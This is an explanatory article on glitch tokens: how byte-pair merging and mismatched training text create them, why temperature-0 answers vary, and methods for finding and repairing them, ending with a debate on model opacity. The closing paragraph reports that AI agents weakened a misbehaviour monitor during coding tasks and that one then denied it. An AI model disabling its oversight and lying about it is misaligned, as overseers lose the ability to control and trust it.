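The token numbers follow the order of the merges. Suppose " TheNitrome" occurs 500 times in the tokenizer's text, always followed by "Fan". When the procedure creates " TheNitrome", no other pair occurs more than 500 times. The new pair, " TheNitrome" plus "Fan", also occurs 500 times, so the procedure merges it next or very soon after. " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer now turns every " TheNitromeFan" into the longer token, so the model never receives the fragment.

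Neighbouring numbers are therefore a warning sign that anyone can find using only the vocabulary, but fragments with more than one common ending may not show it. " practition" can become " practitioner" or " practitioners", so each longer pair was less frequent than the fragment and was added thousands of merges later. The 13 remaining cases of " practition" were mostly misspellings, unusual forms such as "practitioning", and words broken across lines.

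The contributor also found that "ortunately", with 14 occurrences, behaved like a glitch token, while " volunte", with 34, did not. This hints that GPT-2 needs little exposure to a token to handle it normally, but two tokens are too few to establish a threshold.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" comes 1,251 places after "GoldMagikarp". The contributor noted that Reddit also writes the name as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", which has no space before "Solid" and so becomes "u", "/", "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The fragment "GoldMagikarp" occurred in both spellings and the full token in only one, so the fragment was more frequent and formed earlier. This explains the gap better than the contributor's guess that the tokenizer processed more of this user's posts later on. Byte-pair encoding counts the whole text before each merge, so reading order cannot matter.

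The contributor doubted that OpenAI had excluded most glitch tokens from GPT-2's training text, and promised to explain why in a later post. One clue was that GPT-2 continued the prompts "TheNitromeFan" and "SolidGoldMagikarp" in the style of a Reddit comment, suggesting that its training text had included the names in that setting. The contributor gave no comparison with other unusual names, which might have produced the same style. A participant in *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* inferred instead that careless engineers had removed spam after building the tokenizer but before training the model.

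Both accounts explain how a token could be very rare in the model's training text, but they give different causes. Leftover merging makes a fragment rare even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on identical text, while filtering requires the two texts to differ. Merging is enough to explain " TheNitrome", an example Land and Bartolo also use. It cannot explain " TheNitromeFan", which is not part of any longer token. That name must have been common in the tokenizer's text, yet its count in OpenWebText, a re-creation of GPT-2's training text, is zero. Either GPT-2's training text lacked the name, or OpenWebText is missing pages that GPT-2 was trained on.

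Comparing GPT-NeoX with OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer, gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and training text match, and the examples Land and Bartolo list for it are "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which look like pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". Merging seems to leave a small number of bad tokens even when the tokenizer and training text match. OLMo has many more, which suggests that mismatched text accounts for most of the rest.

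### Different answers at temperature 0

None of this explains why davinci-instruct-beta alternated between two answers to " guiActiveUn". Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that a glitch token leaves the model so uncertain that several outputs have nearly equal scores, and that tiny rounding errors then determine which one the model produces.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token. Many people assumed the order varied because the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times.

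*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, corrected this. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result every time. The order of additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

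To measure the effect, the researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in every run. At the next token, the runs split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

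*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that commercial services may also send identical requests to different chips, which is another source of variation besides batches.

These differences are normally too small to matter. A change of one percentage point doesn't affect which token ranks first when the top two have probabilities of 90 and 5 percent, but it can reverse their order when they have 30.1 and 30.0 percent. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) both attribute changed answers at temperature 0 to such near-ties. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models whose probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to the variation.

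The discoverers were therefore right about rounding, and batch size is a main reason it changes. Their guess about near-ties between tokens is plausible for " guiActiveUn", whose two answers diverge after the words "You are", but nobody appears to have published the scores at that point. The best evidence for near-ties comes from janus's test with " SolidGoldMagikarp", in which the base model code-davinci-002 split its probability almost evenly between two tokens, while text-davinci-002 put nearly all of it on one. Within a single model, some glitch tokens may likewise produce near-ties while others don't, which would explain why some drew varying replies and others, such as " Dragonbound", drew the same reply every time.

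## Glitch tokens since 2023, and the argument about opacity

OpenAI's February 2023 patch changed how ChatGPT handled the published strings, but GPT-4 later misread one of them. In June 2023 Willison linked to examples in which GPT-4 read " davidjl", the shortened name of the r/counting user, as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". GPT-4's tokenizer has about twice as many tokens as GPT-3's, and " davidjl" is still a single token in it.

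### Later models

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which use three tokenizers with a total of 182,517 tokens. Each model had to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length. They ran the tests at temperature 0, repeated them five times, and counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any task. They found 7,895 glitch tokens and sorted the wrong answers by hand. The table shows what happened when two of the models failed to repeat a token.

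| Wrong answer | text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3 model) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 53.16% | 72.43% |
| Repeating the question or asking for clarification | 24.35% | 23.90% |
| Misspelling | 12.83% | 1.91% |
| Something unrelated, such as "distribute" | 9.66% | 0.78% |
| Declining to answer | 0% | 0.98% |

The strings became famous because models responded to them with unrelated words, but such responses account for less than 1 percent of GPT-4's failures here. Almost half of GPT-4's glitch tokens contain only symbols, such as brackets and quotation marks, and GPT-4 usually responded to these with a different string of symbols.

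The count of 7,895 covers much more than under-trained tokens. A model doesn't receive the letters of a token, so spelling and counting are hard even for common words. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", apparently mixing in the word "hyphens" from the request. One of GPT-4's listed failures is refusing to repeat a slur, probably because of its safety training. The two Llama 2 models in the study share a tokenizer and, according to Li and colleagues, training data, yet their lists of glitch tokens overlapped by only about 34 percent. If gaps in the training text caused most of the failures, the two lists should have been much more alike.

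*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Henry, January 2025) describes a search for glitch tokens in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 is an openly released language model, and R1 is a version of it that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Henry dropped tokens with nonstandard characters, many of them pieces of Chinese text, which cut the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 70,698. A program then asked V3 twice, in slightly different words, to repeat each remaining token, and Henry checked by hand the responses that didn't match the token.

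Many of them were fragments left over from merging. V3 repeated "CHANTABILITY" as "MERCHANTABILITY", for instance. A stranger case was " Nameeee", which V3 read as an arrow, an emoji or "MR". When Henry asked who "John Nameeee" is, V3 took the name to be John McCain once and John the Baptist another time. It was guessing the missing name from the surrounding words, as ChatGPT had done in 2023. R1 sometimes read " Nameeee" as the marker that ends its written reasoning, and broke off there.

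V3 had learned partial meanings for other tokens. It confused "everydaycalculation" with the names of other tools for learning mathematics. It linked "kasarangang", the word for "moderate" in the Philippine language Cebuano, with temperature. Henry suggested that this link came from how Cebuano Wikipedia uses the word. An untrained embedding could not carry such associations, so these tokens must have appeared in V3's training data, though perhaps too rarely for it to learn to repeat them.

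Readers found gaps in the survey. "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is a single token, but the tokenizer splits it into several pieces when it follows the quotation mark in Henry's request, so the test missed it. Another reader noted that most of the discarded tokens only look garbled and become normal text when the tokenizer decodes them. A third pointed out that the survey doesn't show whether DeepSeek's models have more glitch tokens than GPT or Llama models.

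*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) says the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but its evidence for these two models is thin. For GPT-6 it cites a user's report of an endless repetition loop. For Claude it cites Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), which is about the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash. Hruss suspects that Claude treats the phrase as an unfinished prompt and continues it, which would not require a faulty token. Tang and colleagues' own tests are better evidence that the problem persists. They found glitch tokens in all ten open models they examined, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, both from 2026.

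### Finding the tokens

Testing a whole vocabulary typically took Li and colleagues more than a week, so a good search method first picks out the tokens most likely to be glitches. Land and Bartolo's "Fishing for Magikarp" ranked tokens by signs of under-training in the model's weights. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in January 2026, searched for tokens that make the model uncertain.

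Their program asks the model to repeat a token, writes the start of the answer itself, and stops just where the token should come next. It then measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. This measure is the entropy:

H = −(sum of p × log p over the whole vocabulary)

If one token has a probability of 98 percent and two others have 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.11. If all three have equal probabilities, it is about 1.10.

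Calculating the entropy for every token would be as slow as testing them all. GlitchMiner therefore starts from one token, finds the 32 untested tokens with the nearest embeddings, and estimates their entropy from the slope at the starting point:

estimated H = H(start) + slope · (embedding of new token − embedding of start)

Suppose embeddings have only two entries, the starting token's entropy is 1.5, and the slope is (2, −1). A neighbour whose embedding differs by (0.3, 0.1) has an estimated entropy of 1.5 + 0.6 − 0.1, or 2.0. The program tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, and the one with the highest actual entropy becomes the next starting point. The search stays among neighbours because a straight-line estimate becomes less accurate with distance. A candidate counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in response to each of three differently worded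 requests.

Wu and colleagues compared three methods on ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral families. GlitchHunter, a program by Li and colleagues, looks for clusters of glitch tokens among the embeddings.

| Method | Glitch tokens in first 1,000 tested | In first 2,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchMiner | 612.0 | 980.1 |
| Land and Bartolo's indicators | 553.9 | 885.6 |
| GlitchHunter | 40.9 | 93.0 |

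The results behind these averages differ widely between models. On Mistral-7B, GlitchMiner found 219 glitch tokens in the first 1,000, twice as many as Land and Bartolo's indicators, but on Llama 3.1 8B the indicators found 664 and GlitchMiner 568. GlitchHunter had done far better in Li and colleagues' own tests. Part of the difference may come from their definition of a glitch token, which also included tokens that a model could repeat but not spell or give the length of.

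Glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models. This fits Rumbelow and Watkins's guess that near-ties cause the varying answers at temperature 0.

### Repairing them by cutting the text differently

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, although other sequences of tokens would produce the same text. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which is a glitch token in one model. When they asked about it, the model described a game about building forts, but it described the icon library once they put a space in the middle of the name, which splits it into ordinary tokens.

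Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can repair the token, but it can also break normal ones. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, in which they counted 22,026 glitch tokens. It repaired about 8,100 of them but broke about 10,300 normal tokens, because longer words are often built from the same fragments. Without the merge for "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer can no longer assemble "Infrastructure" and splits it into three pieces.

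GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone. After the tokenizer has turned a text into numbers, GlitchPatch looks for the numbers of known glitch tokens and replaces each with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. To choose the sequence, it ranks the possible cuts with a cheap estimate, then tests the best eight on the model with twelve requests to repeat, spell or measure the string. Each cut that passes a separate set of checks gets a score:

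score = (failures fixed ÷ 12) − 2 × (successes broken ÷ original successes) − 0.02 × (tokens added ÷ 8)

Suppose the model originally passed three of the twelve tests, and a cut that adds two tokens fixes eight failures. If it breaks nothing, its score is 0.667 − 0 − 0.005, or about 0.66. If it breaks one of the three successes, the score falls to about −0.005. GlitchPatch accepts only scores above 0.05, and the winning cut must also pass four further tests not used to choose it.

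Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.10 percent of glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. The best earlier method, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 70.73 percent. No normal token got worse, because GlitchPatch never replaces normal tokens.

The starting figure of 14.88 percent is far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1 percent because Tang and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, included spelling and counting errors. When they counted only failures to repeat a token, GlitchPatch still repaired 82.2 percent. The model can repeat a token correctly without printing the original glitch token, since printing the replacement pieces produces the same text.

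The method worked less well in tasks closer to ordinary use. Across questions about names, exact copying and code completion, all involving glitch tokens, the average accuracy of five models rose from 45.2 to 67.8 percent. In Qwen3.8, 5 percent of the glitch tokens could not be repaired because they could not be split another way. Developers must also rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the model, which took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs.

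### The argument over the video's lesson

The history of the discovery is good evidence for the video's lesson that language models are opaque and unpredictable. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and anyone could have found " SolidGoldMagikarp" in its vocabulary. Nobody designed the failure, or seems to have predicted it. Rumbelow and Watkins came across it while working on something else, and in 2023 they described it as "a previously undocumented failure mode". By then, companies were already building products on GPT-3.

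A LessWrong commenter argued that it is easy to think of a language model as human-like in normal use, but that its replies to a glitch token show how strange it can be on inputs unlike those in its training. A person who sees an unfamiliar symbol doesn't respond with a sinister sentence about a world of madness. The commenter called behaviour on unfamiliar inputs a central source of AI risk, including the risk that a trained system will pursue goals its developers never gave it. Some people dismiss that possibility as science fiction, but a model's replies to " SolidGoldMagikarp" would have sounded like science fiction too.

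The commenter admitted that the comparison with a person may be unfair, because a person can see a symbol's strokes, while a model receives a token as a single unit. The sinister sentence was also a hand-picked reply to an unusually worded request, so it is a poor example of typical behaviour.

The copying test from 2023 is a more serious problem for the commenter's argument. GPT-J failed to copy most of the weird tokens but had no trouble copying nonsense strings, which were also unfamiliar but were made of familiar tokens. A new situation described in ordinary words also reaches the model as familiar tokens, so the glitch-token failures don't show that the model would respond bizarrely to it. The model might still behave badly for other reasons, but that would need separate evidence.

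People who reject the lesson can point out that the fault comes from a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training text, and that researchers now understand its main causes. Another LessWrong commenter made a similar point to a reader who had recognised a psychological type, the "silent oppressor", in the replies to " petertodd". The commenter thought the reader was treating an accident of tokenization as human psychology, and that the technical explanation left little mystery. Researchers can now find many of the faulty tokens from a model's weights and repair most of them without retraining.

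Researchers can now predict some of these failures, not only explain them after someone has found them. Land and Bartolo's indicators can rank a new model's tokens by how likely they are to cause trouble before anyone has asked it a question, and in Wu and colleagues' comparison more than half of the first 1,000 candidates did fail. Nobody has a comparable method for predicting what a model will output in place of such a token. For example, the guess that GPT-2 would print "pioneer" was wrong.

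GlitchPatch also depends on trial and error. Tang and colleagues tried undoing one, two or three levels of merges in two models, and found that two levels worked best for Qwen3.8 and three for Llama 3.1 8B. They also had to test combinations of replacement tokens, even when the model handled each token well alone. In Qwen3.8, testing only the most promising split repaired 71.83 percent of glitch tokens, while testing eight repaired 87.50 percent. So a repair can work well even though nobody can say in advance which split the model will handle best.

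Critics of the lesson can also reply that a fault in rare inputs is weak evidence about ordinary ones. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2 percent of three large collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, which seems to contradict the claim that such inputs are rare, but their broad definition inflates this figure. It includes "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", which must have appeared in every model's training data. Tokens that were almost absent from a model's training data should be much rarer in ordinary text, unless people's use of language has changed since.

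A string that is rare overall can still be common for particular users. Someone who works with the "fortawesome" icons would encounter the fault every day, as would someone whose product name or database field happened to contain a glitch token. Glitch tokens are therefore a practical reliability problem, but they aren't a guide to how models behave on the familiar tokens that make up nearly all text.

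### Newer examples of opacity

More recent evidence for opacity concerns the reasoning that models write before an answer. In 2026 Miles appeared in another Computerphile video, "The AI Language We Can't Read". According to Summify's automatic summary, the video discusses the danger that training will make this reasoning too compressed for people to follow or move it into internal calculations. People would then be unable to read a model's reasoning even when its answers were correct, whereas with a glitch token the model fails to read a person's text.

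In October 2026 OpenAI reported that during two coding tasks its agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, had weakened a system for monitoring misbehaviour. One agent then denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company said it had no satisfying explanation, the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026). Glitch tokens, by contrast, had a partial explanation from the first week. Their failures are mostly errors in reading or copying text, while the agents failed in how they carried out a task. A tester can check every token in a vocabulary against a known right answer, but no one can list every situation an agent might meet.
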